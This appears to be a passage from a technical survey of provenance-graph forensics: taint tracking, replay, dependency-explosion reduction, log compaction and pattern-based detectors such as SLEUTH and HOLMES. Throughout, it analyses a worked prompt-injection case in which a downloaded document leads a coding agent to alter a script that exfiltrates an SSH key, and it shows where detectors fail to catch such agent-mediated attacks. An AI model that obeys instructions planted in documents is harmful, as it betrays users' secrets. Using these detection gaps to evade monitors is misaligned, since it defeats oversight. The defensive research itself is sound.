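| Stolen screenshots | 1 h 13 min | 7,327 | 1,348 | 156 | 90.5% | 0% |
| Camera spying | 39 min | 5,308 | 1,603 | 96 | 32.0% | 0% |
| Microphone spying | 30 min | 4,909 | 992 | 49 | 39.7% | 0% |

Before replay, between 29.3% and 90.5% of the links were false in each of the 15 analyses, which included forward traces and traces between two points. After replay, false links remained in only two analyses, both of the network scan. This is a large improvement, but the recordings were short and the researchers did not report how many real links the replay missed.

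Rain's recording slowed processor-heavy benchmarks by 3.22% on average, and programs that mostly read and write files or use the network by up to 50%. It used 2.5 to 4 GB of storage a day on a desktop computer. For the five traces between two points, Rain replayed 82 of 1,408 process groups (5.8%), and the analyses took about 6 to 51 minutes. Rain follows data on one machine only, but *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking* later extended the approach to several machines.

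### Changing the input

Even perfect tracking of copied and computed data can miss counterfactual dependence. In *LDX*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues describe a program that uses an employee's job title to choose a rule for a pay rise, then sends the amount over a network. The program never copies the title into its output, but anyone who sees the amount may be able to work out the title. A taint tracker can catch this by also marking whatever depends on the program's choice between branches, but this produces many weak links, in which many different inputs would have led to the same output. Such links caused Rain's remaining false positives in the network scan.

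Kwon and colleagues instead run two copies of the program simultaneously and change the chosen input in one. If the outputs differ, the output depends on that input. The second copy reuses the results of the first copy's system calls wherever possible, so that unrelated differences, such as the time of day, don't affect the comparison. A counter in each copy tracks its progress so that the two can be realigned after they take different branches.

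Running the second copy slowed programs by an average of 6.08% when a separate processor was free to run it. Two existing taint trackers found only 31.47% and 20% of the leaks and attacks that LDX found. These two percentages use LDX's own results as the standard, so they do not show how many cases all three tools missed. LDX also requires the program's source code and does not detect leaks through timing. Because running everything twice roughly doubles processor and memory use, Kwon, Wang and colleagues (2018) later developed a way to infer such dependences from ordinary audit logs.

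Neither taint tracking nor replay settles whether config.pdf influenced code-proc's edit if a language model on another company's server chose that edit. Taint tracking on the local machine stops at the network connection. Tracking inside the model would probably not help much, because the model computes its reply from the whole prompt, so nearly every word of the reply would be marked. Replay gives code-proc the same recorded reply again and cannot produce the model's reply to a different document. To test whether the document's instructions led to the edit, an investigator would have to send the model the same request without them, repeating it several times because the replies may vary.

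## Dependency explosion and how it is reduced

The third premise was that investigators can cut the graph to a readable size. The main obstacle is dependency explosion, in which a trace grows to include mostly unrelated events because the graph links each output of a long-running process to all of the process's earlier inputs. Several methods reduce it, and some shrink traces from browsers and servers by a factor of ten or more. Each method assumes that some possible influences can be ignored or left until later, and several of these assumptions fit AI agents poorly.

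### How a trace explodes

Suppose a process reads n inputs and then writes m outputs. The graph then implies up to n × m dependencies. If the inputs and outputs alternate, as when a browser loads a page and then saves a file, k times over, the first file has one possible source, the second has two, and the total is

1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2.

If each file came from the page loaded just before it, only k of these dependencies are real. For k = 225, that is 225 of the 25,425 dependencies the graph implies.

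*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who kept Firefox and an email program open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. One email contained a link to a harmful program, which the user downloaded and ran. The backward trace from that program led to Firefox and from there to 225 network connections, only one of which had delivered the file. It also led to the email program and all 14 emails. Timing did not identify the right connection, because the connection closest in time to the file being saved was to Google, and 21 harmless connections had been active between the visit to the malicious page and the save.

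The problem spreads when one process reads what another has written. In a second example, an employee opened three secret files and two web pages in a text editor, copied text from one secret file into one of the pages, and later downloaded that page at home. The company's web server had read both pages and then answered 38 connections. The graph therefore showed 3 × 38 = 114 possible leaks, only one of them real. Because either page could have carried the text, there were 228 possible paths. With four processes in a row and ten files passing between each process and the next, there would be 10³ = 1,000 paths from each input of the first process to each output of the last. A tracing program visits each node only once and does not need to list these paths, but an analyst still has to work out which of them mattered.

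Files can also cause a dependency explosion. In *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar (2020) point to .bash_history, the file where the Linux shell bash keeps a user's past commands. Like the list of current users on BackTracker's honeypot, this file links every session to all earlier ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, an intruder edited the file to hide his tracks, and the forward trace from the break-in grew to 348 processes and 512 files.

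Dependency explosion remains unsolved. Wang and colleagues report in their 2026 paper on MINOS that tracing still breaks down at processes that interact with thousands of entities, such as bash or Windows's svchost.exe, and that attack events usually make up less than 0.001% of a machine's records.

### Dividing a process into units

An execution unit is a slice of a long-running process that handles one task, and the graph treats it as a separate node. If each of k units has one input and one output, dividing the process this way reduces the number of implied dependencies from k(k + 1)/2 to k.

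BEEP, built by Lee and colleagues, finds these slices from the way programs are written. A long-running program usually has a loop that waits for an event, such as a mouse click or a network request, handles it, and waits again. The researchers examined 94 long-running Linux programs, 51 of them servers, and found such a loop in every one. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit.

1. It runs the program on a few typical tasks and logs every loop. It keeps the loops that receive input or produce output and that sit inside at most one other loop. Firefox had 25,564 loops, of which nine qualified.
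2. It looks for places where one unit hands work to another through memory. In the Apache web server, for example, one part of the program accepts a connection and puts it in a queue, and another part takes it out and answers it. Each request has its own block of memory, so BEEP looks for instructions that use a different block in each unit. It ignores blocks that many units share, such as the buffer for log messages, since these would connect every request to every other.
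3. It modifies the program to make a special system call at the start of each unit and at each handover, so that both appear in the audit log.
4. When tracing backward, it links an output only to inputs of the same unit, or of units connected to it by a recorded event or handover.

In the browser example, this reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23, and the trace still led to the right email. The graph of the leaked document shrank from 51 edges to 6. For 100 files chosen at random from a day's use of one computer, the average graph shrank from 786 edges to 67. The modified programs ran at most 1.4% slower, not counting the overhead of the audit log.

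BEEP's weak point is the trial runs in its first two steps. If they miss a kind of handover, BEEP cuts a real connection. Lee and colleagues repeated the training for five programs with smaller sets of tasks and found no harm to the results. In *MPI*, however, Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2017) trained BEEP on Firefox without using the "back" button, and the trace of their example attack broke at a page where the user had often clicked links and gone back. A broken trace can be worse than a huge one, because the analyst cannot tell from a small, tidy graph that something is missing.

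The .bash_history case shows a related risk. BEEP correctly reduced that test trace to four processes and one file, because it found no handover from the unit that read the history to the units that started other programs. But if the intruder had planted a command in the history and the user had later recalled and run it, BEEP would probably have missed a real dependency. The researchers did not test such a case, so this is an inference from BEEP's design.

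If a program has not been prepared for BEEP, the system treats the whole process as one unit. The trace is then as large as it would be without BEEP, but it loses no connections.

*ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) uses the same units as BEEP but makes a log entry only when a unit writes a file or sends data. It keeps a list in memory of the sources each unit has read from, and includes that list in the entry. Reads that never lead to an output are not logged, which saves a great deal of storage and also removes nodes from the graph. In five staged attacks, BEEP's graphs had between 148 and 864 nodes and ProTracer's had between 82 and 305, with the same sources and processes in both.

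ProTracer can also miss handovers. It ignores what a program writes to its own log files, because every unit writes to them and they would link unrelated requests. This is sensible for most investigations, but it would hide an attack in which a website visitor puts instructions in a request, the server copies the request into its log, and an AI agent later reads the log to diagnose a fault.

MPI addresses a different weakness. A single pass through the loop can be too small to mean anything to an investigator. Firefox handles every scroll and click in a separate pass, and five minutes of browsing with 11 tabs produced thousands of nodes under BEEP. With MPI, a developer instead marks the data structures that represent a task, such as a browser tab, and a compiler adds code wherever the program switches tasks. From 36 marks in Firefox's roughly 8 million lines of source code, the compiler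 found 6,867 such places. Across the programs the researchers examined, their trial runs had reached fewer than 20% of these places, which suggests that a method based on training could miss many of them.

Because a developer can mark several structures, the investigator can choose the unit afterwards. In one test, an administrator had accidentally exposed classified files on a file server. The graph had 962 nodes with BEEP's units, 224 with one unit per connection and 78 with one per user. The smallest graph is best for finding out who took which files, but it merges all of a user's visits, so it would be a poor choice for working out what happened within one of them.

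How much MPI improves on BEEP depends heavily on the case. Over 13 staged attacks, MPI produced a quarter as many units as BEEP, but its attack graphs still had 92% as many nodes and 83% as many edges, because most of these attacks followed simple paths. MPI also requires the program's source code and someone to mark it. In *autoMPI*, Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues later worked on automating the marking.

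### Letting suspicion weaken along a path

All three of these systems require changes to the programs under observation. Hossain and colleagues doubt that software vendors will make such changes, so their system, MORSE, works from ordinary audit logs. It gives each process and file a trust score between 0 and 1, where anything below 0.5 is suspicious. Data from an unknown address might start at 0. In simplified form, the rules for a process with score s and a file with score x are:

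- When the process reads the file, s becomes min(s, x).
- When the process writes to the file, x becomes min(s + a, x), where a is a small bonus.
- At regular intervals, s becomes max(s, d·s + (1 − d)·0.75), where d is between 0 and 1. A low score therefore rises gradually towards 0.75.

A process that runs suspect code gets neither the bonus nor the recovery, so suspicion passes through it undiminished. The more lenient treatment of ordinary programs rests on two assumptions about attacks. A harmful file that takes over a good program usually does so soon after the program reads it. To spread through a series of good programs, an attacker needs a new way to take over each one, which becomes less likely with every step.

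After a trustworthy process reads a file with a score of 0, the process's score after k intervals is 0.75(1 − dᵏ). With an illustrative value of d = 0.5, the score is 0.375 after one interval and about 0.56 after two, at which point the process is no longer suspicious.

On data from two government-sponsored exercises with staged attacks, these rules cut false alarms by more than a factor of ten and made the attack graphs 35 times smaller. Hossain and colleagues report that the rules missed no significant attacker activity. In one attack, an intruder encrypted a user's files for ransom just before the user ran a routine backup of them. An ordinary forward trace from the harmful program had tens of thousands of nodes, most from harmless activity such as the backup.

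The method can miss an attack that acts slowly through a trusted program. In the config.pdf example, code-proc changed the script 30 seconds after reading the document. If d were 0.5 and the interval ten seconds, code-proc's score would have recovered to 0.66 by then, and MORSE would have treated the altered script as harmless. Different settings could avoid this, but the assumption that an input's influence fades with time would still be doubtful, because an AI agent may act on an instruction an hour after reading it if the instruction remains in the language model's context.

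### Following rare events first

PrioTracker, published in 2018, changes the order of the search and leaves the graph as it is. Because an analyst has limited time, the system follows rare or previously unseen dependencies first. In the example, it would examine the script's read of id_rsa early if the script had never opened that file before, and leave the shared libraries that every program loads until later. It misses any dependencies it has not reached when time runs out.

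NoDoze, a later system, scores whole paths by their rarity. In *The Case for LLM-Enhanced Backward Tracking*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system on three attacks from the OpTC recordings.

| Attack | Edges before | Edges after | Share of attack events kept | Share of remaining edges that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 829,000 | 126 | 68% | 14% |
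| Case 2 | 1.4 million | 221 | 71% | 16% |
| Case 3 | 1.8 million | 252 | 65% | 9% |

NoDoze produced a graph small enough for an analyst to read, at 252 edges, but it left out about a third of each attack, and most of what it kept was unrelated to the attack. These figures come from a competing system's developers and cover only three cases, but they show why the size of the final graph is a poor measure of success.

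Relying on rarity can miss attacks and flag harmless activity. Administrators often use PowerShell, the Windows command shell, to contact other machines, so an attacker who does the same looks normal. Hossain and colleagues add that attackers control how their own programs behave and can avoid unusual steps on purpose. In the ransom attack, the backup was reading many newly created files, so its harmless reads would also have counted as rare.

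### Where to divide an agent's session

An agent program also runs in a loop, and on each pass it sends the model the conversation so far, receives a reply, and carries out any action the reply requests. BEEP would presumably treat each pass as a unit, but unlike requests to a web server, the passes are not independent. The conversation, known as the model's context, contains the user's request, web pages, files and the results of earlier actions, and any of these may shape the next action.

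BEEP's search for handovers might not reconnect the passes that were split apart. Every pass reads the same conversation and adds to it, so the conversation could look much like Apache's log buffer in memory, which BEEP deliberately ignores. If so, BEEP would discard the main channel by which a document influences an agent. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the result would depend on how the agent program stores the conversation.

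One option is to treat every item in the context as a possible cause of every later action. *SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2017), a forerunner of MORSE, similarly gives each output, by default, the lowest trust level of any of its inputs. Its developers accept that this rule marks too much because it does not miss attacks.

The other approach is to begin a new unit at each prompt, assuming that a new request starts a new task. AgentLoupe, a recorder for AI agents, does this while keeping a pointer to the earlier unit. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) say they have not yet measured how often their labels link too much or too little, so the comparison below relies on an example.

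Suppose the code agent's context already contained 30 other items from the same session when it read config.pdf. If every item counts as a possible cause, the backward trace includes the document but doesn't distinguish it from the other 30. The forward trace is also too broad, because every file the agent changes later in the session appears to depend on config.pdf. An agent that browses the web would soon have all its work marked as untrusted, and the mark would no longer help anyone choose what to examine.

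Starting a new unit at each prompt works well in the original example. The planning agent gave the code agent one job, to read the document and update the script, so both events fall within one unit and the 30 older items are excluded. But suppose the user had instructed the code agent directly, first asking for a summary of config.pdf and then, at 10:02:30, asking it to update the script. The read at 10:02:10 would belong to the first unit and the edit at 10:02:40 to the second. Dividing the events this way would remove the link between them, even though the document was still in the context when the model generated the edit. An investigator would trace the stolen key back to the user's harmless second request and might conclude that the agent had produced the malicious code on its own.

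| A new unit begins at | One prompt for both steps | A separate prompt for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Each model reply | Link to config.pdf lost | Link to config.pdf lost |
| Each prompt | Link kept, older items removed | Link to config.pdf lost |
| Each session | Link kept, among 31 candidates | Link kept, among 31 candidates |

A pointer to the previous unit, like AgentLoupe's, would preserve the link in the second case. But an investigator who followed every pointer would end up with the whole session again.

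A better approach may be to record which items were in the context each time the model chose an action, and to link the action only to those items. The document would remain a candidate in both versions of the example, while anything that had left the context would be excluded. The investigator could examine the newest items first without deleting any, much as PrioTracker examines rare events before common ones. Agent programs sometimes replace a long conversation with a summary, so the summary would need links to everything it was based on.

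This would still leave up to 31 items that could have caused the edit. Testing all 31 by repeating the request ten times without each one would take 310 runs. Removing half the remaining candidates at a time would narrow them to one in about five rounds, or about 50 runs at ten per round. Halving works only if a single item was responsible.

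## Storage cost and what can safely be discarded

Most of the methods in the last section shrink a trace during an investigation, so an analyst who doubts the result can go back to the full log. Deleting events from the log itself is riskier because it is permanent. But most events in a log are reads and writes, many of them repeats, and removing the right ones leaves every backward trace unchanged. In the most careful tests, this cut the number of events by about a factor of seven. Some detectors need the deleted events, though. AI agents also add a second record, which is more sensitive than an audit log.

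### How much a machine records

*LogGC* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) logged a moderately busy client and server for six days. *NodeMerge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) collected events from 75 machines at a company research laboratory. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) measured three servers in the authors' laboratory and two desktops from DARPA's Engagement 2. The table gives daily averages.

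| Machine | Length of recording | Log per machine per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 6 days | 1.2 GB | Lee and colleagues |
| Server | 6 days | 3.18 GB | Lee and colleagues |
| 75 laboratory machines | 27 days | 0.66 GB | Tang and colleagues |
| File and remote-login server | 1 week | 0.96 GB | Hossain and colleagues |
| Web server | 1 week | 0.19 GB | Hossain and colleagues |
| Mail server | 1 week | 0.17 GB | Hossain and colleagues |
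| DARPA Linux desktop | 1 or 2 weeks | 0.9 to 1.8 GB | Hossain and colleagues |
| DARPA Windows desktop | 8 days | 0.26 GB | Hossain and colleagues |

The Linux desktop figure is a range because the paper gives the length of that recording as one week in one place and two in another. The Windows figure is low partly because the recording left out network reads and writes. All these measurements are at least eight years old, and later recordings can be much larger. The Linux desktop's graph had 1.1 million nodes, whereas Kimm and colleagues put the graph of a single machine in Engagement 5 at about 30 million.

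Fei, Li and colleagues (2021) point out that tracing cannot reliably uncover an intrusion unless the log reaches back to its start. *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2014 finding that patient intruders stayed hidden for 188 days on average. At 1 GB a day, 188 days of logs take up 188 GB for one machine and 37.6 petabytes for a bank with 200,000 machines. Xu and colleagues' own estimates for such a bank range from 17 petabytes (half a year at 0.5 GB a day) to 70 petabytes (a full year at 1 GB a day). Keeping a full year of logs is safer because some intruders stayed hidden much longer than the 188-day average.

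Storing this much data may cost less than it sounds. Tang and colleagues estimated that cutting the bank's logs by 56%, after another method had already reduced them, would save over half a million dollars a year. That implies an annual bill of around $900,000 for the partly reduced logs, or $4.50 per machine. Prices have changed since 2018, but speed was probably the tighter constraint even then. Solid-state drives cost five times as much as hard disks of the same capacity, and hard disks four times as much as tape, so the cheapest storage was also the slowest to search. Hossain and colleagues cite a test in which graph databases could not find shortest paths among 128 million edges on a computer with 256 GB of memory.

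### When an event is redundant

An event is redundant if removing it does not change the result of any backward or forward trace. Suppose code-proc reads config.pdf in a thousand small pieces between 10:02:10 and 10:02:20, and the log records each read. The document does not change during those ten seconds, and code-proc writes nothing until it edits the script at 10:02:40. A backward trace from the script reaches code-proc, and a thousand edges lead from there to the same document with the same history. A forward trace from the document reaches code-proc through any one of those edges. The log can therefore keep a single edge, marked with the times of the first and last reads.

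Xu and colleagues turned this into a rule that a program can check quickly. Two events of the same type from u to v can merge if nothing flows into u between their end times and nothing flows out of v between their start times. The first condition ensures that u has the same history both times, and the second ensures that v passed nothing on in the meantime.

The rule is stricter than necessary. If code-proc writes a line to an output file after each read, none of the reads can merge, because information flows out of code-proc between them. But the document has not changed, so reading it again exposes code-proc to nothing new. Hossain and colleagues' method creates a new version of an entity only when a new influence reaches it and the old version has already influenced something else. If the latest version of the document already has an edge to code-proc, another read can be discarded.

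| Case | Events in the log | Left by Xu and colleagues' rule | Left by Hossain and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reads of an unchanged file | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 reads, each followed by a write to the same output file | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 reads, with another process changing the file halfway | 1,001 | 3 | 3 |

The larger saving comes with a slightly weaker guarantee. Every backward trace still finds the same entities, and so does a forward trace that starts just after something new could have influenced its starting entity. A forward trace from config.pdf at an arbitrary later time may give a different answer. Hossain and colleagues argue that nobody needs such a trace, because a file can become harmful only when something happens to it.

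That argument assumes a complete record, and recorders can lose events. Suppose an intruder changed a file at noon and the recorder missed the write. The reads after noon would look like repeats of the morning's reads, so the method could discard them. If an investigator later discovered the change by comparing the file with a backup, the full log would show who read the file after noon, but the reduced log might not.

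### Four ways to reduce a log

LogGC borrows the idea of garbage collection from programming languages, which free any memory that a program can no longer reach. It starts from the files and processes that still exist, works backward through the log, and keeps only the events that could have influenced them. When a program creates a temporary file, reads it back and deletes it, LogGC can discard the log entries for those steps.

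But intruders also delete files. In an example from the LogGC paper, a hijacked browser downloads a malicious library. The ls command later loads the library, which deletes an important file and then itself. Since neither file still exists, the basic rule would erase most of the record of the attack. LogGC therefore keeps deletions and the events that led to them, except for temporary files that only one process ever touched. Such temporary files made up 80% of the deleted files in logs from five users. A rule based only on surviving files and processes would also erase e7 and e8 from the config.pdf example once dump-proc ended, because sending a key to another machine changes nothing on this one. To preserve evidence of theft, a collector has to count outgoing data as a lasting effect.

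LogGC made client logs 14 times smaller and server logs 37 times smaller, but only with programs modified to mark execution units, as in BEEP. Hossain and colleagues' recordings had no such marks, and fewer than 3% of the operations involved files that were later removed, so garbage collection could have saved at most 3%. Deleting events based on units also makes errors in identifying those units permanent. If BEEP misses a handover between two units, an investigator can normally repeat the trace without dividing the process into units, but not after LogGC has deleted the events on the other side of the handover.

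Xu and colleagues tested their rule on a month of data from 31 machines and reduced the data by a factor of 2.27. They also developed a looser version for bursts, which groups a process that has more than 20 events in five seconds with everything it touches. It ignores the order of events within the group but preserves what flows in and out. This raised the factor to 3.33, with a false positive rate of 0.2%, compared with 13.9% for merging all similar events within a fixed time. Also removing temporary files and some special system files raised the factor to 4.35.

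Hossain and colleagues merge only reads, writes and the loading of program code, which typically make up over 95% of events. They keep every process start, renaming and deletion. The method described above, which they call full dependence preservation, reduced the number of events by a factor of 7 on average, compared with 1.8 for Xu and colleagues' rule on the same data. A second version, source dependence preservation, reached 9.2. Its guarantee covers only traces to and from original sources, such as network connections and files older than the log, and it may change the path an analyst sees between two entities.

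Full dependence preservation also made the log files 35.3 times smaller on average, which would shrink 188 GB to about 5.3 GB. A factor of 8 came from writing roughly the same information in a more compact format, and discarding events contributed only a further factor of about 4.4. An organisation worried about losing evidence could therefore get much of the reduction from the format alone. The compact graph of the Linux desktop's 72.6 million events fitted into 111 MB of memory, where a backward and a forward trace together took 1.12 milliseconds on average.

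NodeMerge exploits a different kind of repetition, in which a program loads the same files each time it starts. Perl, for example, loads the same eight libraries before running any script. NodeMerge learns such groups of read-only files from past logs and replaces each group with one node, which it can expand again when an investigator asks. It loses the order in which the program read the files. If a process later writes to one of these files, NodeMerge stops using the groups that contain it. It reduced logs by a factor of 33.7 on a data-analysis server and 4.2 on ordinary machines. It could suit machines that run AI agents, since an agent's commands often start the same few programs repeatedly, but Tang and colleagues' data predate such agents.

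| Method | What it removes | Reduction factor | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogGC | Events with no lasting effect | 14 (client), 37 (server) | The history of activity that left no lasting effect |
| Xu and colleagues, strict rule | Repeats with nothing relevant in between | 2.27 | The times and number of the merged events |
| Xu and colleagues, with bursts | Also repeats within a burst | 3.33 | The order of events within a burst |
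| Full dependence preservation | Repeats that add no new influence | 7 | Forward traces from arbitrary times |
| Source dependence preservation | Also links not needed to reach a source | 9.2 | Some traces between intermediate entities |
| NodeMerge | Separate entries for start-up files | 4.2 to 33.7 | The order of reads within a group |

Except for the direct comparison on Hossain and colleagues' data, these factors come from different machines and can't be used to rank the methods. The evidence that reduced logs still support investigations is also fairly limited. Hossain and colleagues recovered the same entities in five attacks from Engagement 2, and Tang and colleagues obtained the same backward traces in ten staged cases and from 11,587 randomly chosen events. In *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (2020), Michael, Mink and colleagues objected that earlier work had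 checked only specific attack scenarios, and proposed a way to measure how much useful evidence each method retains.

Some later work avoids the problem by discarding nothing. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025) describes a storage system that encodes the whole graph compactly while still letting investigators query it, and reports tests on seven datasets with over a billion log entries. The storage is lossless because missing data could cause programs that use the graph to miss attacks.

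### What detectors lose

The guarantees above cover traces but not the number or timing of events. A program that reads a customer database once a day and one that reads it a thousand times at three in the morning may have identical edges in a reduced graph. A detector that learns normal behaviour from event counts or times could then no longer distinguish the two programs.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *ProvG-Searcher* (2023) says that reductions designed to preserve traces are not ideal for learning how parts of a graph relate to each other. The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) says that most detection algorithms still work after Xu and colleagues' strict reduction, because it keeps the shape of the graph. The survey is probably right about detectors that use only which entities are connected. Bilot and colleagues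 list removing redundant edges as an optional step before training a detector.

Log reduction is more likely to affect other detectors. PrioTracker and NoDoze rely on how rare events are, and a common event may look rare if the log counts a thousand occurrences as one. Bilot and colleagues' framework can split a graph into batches with a fixed number of edges. After a sevenfold reduction, each batch would cover about seven times as much activity, so a detector trained on full logs would receive data unlike its training data.

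One remedy that adds little storage is to keep a count with each merged edge. ExecWeave, a recorder for AI agents, does this (Wong and Chen, 2026). In the paper's example, seventeen file openings become one edge that stores the count and the times of the first and last observations. The edge doesn't record how the openings were spaced, so seventeen spread over a day would look the same as sixteen in the first minute and one in the last. Another option is to run the detector on the full stream of events and reduce only the stored copy, but then nobody could later run a better detector over the original data.

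### What agents add

An organisation that runs AI agents has to store the agent trace as well as the system events. The size of the trace depends heavily on how the agent software saves it, because the software usually sends the whole conversation to the model on every pass. If each of k passes adds c kilobytes, saving every request in full takes

c · k(k + 1)/2

kilobytes, while saving each new item once takes only c · k. As an illustration, with 200 passes and 8 KB per pass, the totals are about 161 MB and 1.6 MB. Ten such sessions a day would fill 1.6 GB if the software saved every request in full, which is more than the entire audit log of Lee and colleagues' client. Saving each item once and listing which items were in the context on each pass gives the same information. With 16 bytes per reference, the lists would add only about 0.3 MB per session.

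Reducing the system log can also make it harder to match with the agent trace. Hossain and colleagues treat everything a machine receives from one address and port within ten minutes as a single source. An agent might receive dozens of model replies from the same address in that time. The reduced graph would still link the model's server to the agent's edits, but might not show which reply came before each edit.

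The privacy risk is harder to reduce than the size. A typical audit log shows that dump-proc read id_rsa, but not the key itself. If an agent displayed the file through a tool, the agent trace could contain the key, along with any emails, medical questions or source code that the user had shared. An intruder who obtained the trace would not need to search the machine for them. Even before AI agents, Lu and Miklau (2008) observed in *Log Sanitization* that an accurate database history can seriously threaten privacy, and that rules limiting how long organisations keep data conflict with accurate auditing.

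One compromise is to keep the graph for a year or more but delete the text sooner, keeping only a fingerprint of each item. An investigator who later found a copy of config.pdf could confirm that it was the document in the agent's context. The fingerprints should depend on a secret key, because otherwise anyone could identify short texts, such as a name or a password, by testing likely guesses.

Even so, deleting the text limits what an investigator can establish. An investigator can test a document's influence by repeating the request without it, but this requires the exact text of the rest of the conversation. If a company deleted its agents' text after 30 days and discovered an intrusion after 188 days, it could still trace the stolen key back to the agent's edit, but it could no longer run that test.

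## Recognising a known pattern of attack in the graph

The fourth premise was that an analyst or a detector can tell a harmful chain from harmless work. One way is to write down what an attack looks like and search the graph for it. The description can be a forbidden combination of events, a series of stages, or a complete attack from a published report. In DARPA's exercises, such detectors found staged intrusions among millions of harmless events. Their rules are based on the assumptions that attacks come from outside and that a program does not follow instructions in its data, and neither assumption is safe for AI agents.

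### Tags for trust and secrecy

SLEUTH, which Hossain and colleagues presented in 2017, labels every node with tags for trustworthiness and confidentiality. A trustworthiness tag is "benign authentic" (from a trusted source that the system can verify), "benign" or "unknown". A confidentiality tag is "secret", "sensitive", "private" or "public". Tags spread with the data along the graph's edges, a process called tag propagation. By default, an output gets the lowest trustworthiness and the highest confidentiality of its inputs.

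Each process has separate trustworthiness tags for its code and its data. A browser that opens an unknown web page now holds unknown data, but its own code is still benign. SLEUTH raises an alarm when:

- a process runs or loads a file that is less trustworthy than the process's code
- a process changes a file that is more trustworthy than the process's code
- a process with unknown code sends data over the network after reading something sensitive or secret
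- a process with unknown code makes a file or a region of memory executable.

The table applies these rules to the config.pdf example, which is not in the SLEUTH paper. It assumes that someone has marked id_rsa as secret, that the agents' own programs are benign, and that SLEUTH is using its optional rule that anything a shell reads counts as code.

| Event | Change in tags | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
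| e1: web-proc receives the download | web-proc's data become unknown | – |
| e2: web-proc writes config.pdf | config.pdf becomes unknown | – |
| e3: code-proc reads config.pdf | code-proc's data become unknown | – |
| e4: code-proc writes sqldump.sh | sqldump.sh becomes unknown | – |
| e5: exec-proc starts dump-proc | dump-proc starts with benign code | – |
| e6: dump-proc reads sqldump.sh | dump-proc's code becomes unknown | Untrusted code |
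| e7: dump-proc reads id_rsa | dump-proc becomes secret | – |
| e8: dump-proc sends data | 198.51.100.7 becomes secret | Data leak |

The first alarm comes three seconds before the data leave the machine. But without the optional rule for shells, SLEUTH would treat sqldump.sh as data and raise neither alarm. The rule as printed also replaces the shell's tags at every read, so reading the trustworthy id_rsa would tag dump-proc as benign again just before e8. A working version has to keep the lowest trust level the shell has reached.

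A larger problem is that there is no alarm if code-proc itself reads the key and sends it away, because its code is benign. SLEUTH classes the text of config.pdf as data even if the language model follows it as an instruction. Treating everything an agent reads as code would close this gap, but every agent that had opened a web page would then count as running unknown code. The developer who edits a script according to a vendor's manual would also set off the same two alarms as the attack.

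After an alarm, SLEUTH searches backward for the lowest-weight path to an untrusted source. Edges between unknown nodes have low weights and edges from benign nodes have high weights, so the search tends to stay within the suspicious part of the graph. A forward search then finds what the attacker affected.

DARPA's red team, which played the attackers, tested SLEUTH on Windows, Linux and FreeBSD machines in eight campaigns of two or four days each. The recordings covered 358 hours and about 73 million events. Hossain and colleagues had to submit their findings before they saw the red team's account. SLEUTH reconstructed all eight campaigns, correctly identifying 174 files, processes and connections and missing two because nobody had listed certain files as sensitive. The red team also counted 21 entities as wrongly identified, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to administrators' work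 after the exercise, when the recorder should have been off. The red team reported a few further attacks as missed, some of them in data the researchers had not examined. In two campaigns, the recorders failed to capture some of the attack activity.

The analysis times in the paper's table add up to just under four minutes, although the total given in its text is under three. The largest campaign's 38.5 million events were reduced to a graph of 130 events.

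The number of alarms was less impressive. Across the five Windows and Linux campaigns, separate tags for code and data cut the alarms from about 264,000 to about 5,600, of which some 5,300 were leak alarms from a single campaign. An analyst would read the reconstructed graph rather than each alarm, but the leak rule was clearly matching a lot of ordinary activity. In a separate test, four servers ran for a total of 329 hours without any alarms, even while installing software updates, though this required a rule exempting the standard updater. Hossain and colleagues say they do not expect office users to download unknown code from random sites, but a coding agent may do so many times a day.

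### Scoring connected stages

An analyst can tell little about an intruder's progress from an alarm about one event. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) matches events to seven stages of an intrusion: the initial compromise, a foothold, higher privileges, reconnaissance inside the network, movement to other machines, completion of the mission, and removal of traces. Its rules draw on ATT&CK, a public catalogue that then described close to 200 techniques. Most rules have prerequisites. For example, reading a password file counts as reconnaissance only if a path in the graph connects it to an earlier initial compromise.

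HOLMES also ignores weak connections, which are those with a path factor above a chosen limit. The path factor is the smallest number of processes an attacker would have to take over to control the whole path, counting a process and everything it starts as one. If a hijacked web server starts a shell, the path factor is 1. If the server writes to its error log and an administrator later opens the log with an unrelated program, the path factor is 2, because the attacker would need a second exploit for that program.

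It then combines the stages into a score and raises an alarm if

S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇ ≥ τ,

where Sᵢ is the severity of the worst event in stage i, wᵢ is a weight and τ is the threshold. Severity is 2, 6, 8 or 10, from low to critical, and a stage with no events counts as 1. Multiplying rewards breadth. With all weights set to 1, the main example in the paper, which covers six stages, scores 36,864, while a single event of high severity scores 8.

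In the config.pdf example, HOLMES would rate running the altered script critical (10), contacting the outside address low (2), reading the key moderate (6) and leaking it high (8), for a score of 960. But if the agents ran as separate services, the path from web-proc to the script would have a path factor of 2. With a limit of 1, HOLMES would then count only the original download, and the score would be 2. The path factor, like MORSE's scoring, is based on the assumption that an attacker needs a new exploit for each program, but an agent that follows instructions in a document can pass an attack on without one.

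HOLMES also learns which matches are common in normal use and ignores them unless a process transfers more bytes than usual. This helps with a web server that reads the password file once at start-up. It would be weak protection for a private key on a machine where agents edit and run scripts all day, because the key is only a few kilobytes.

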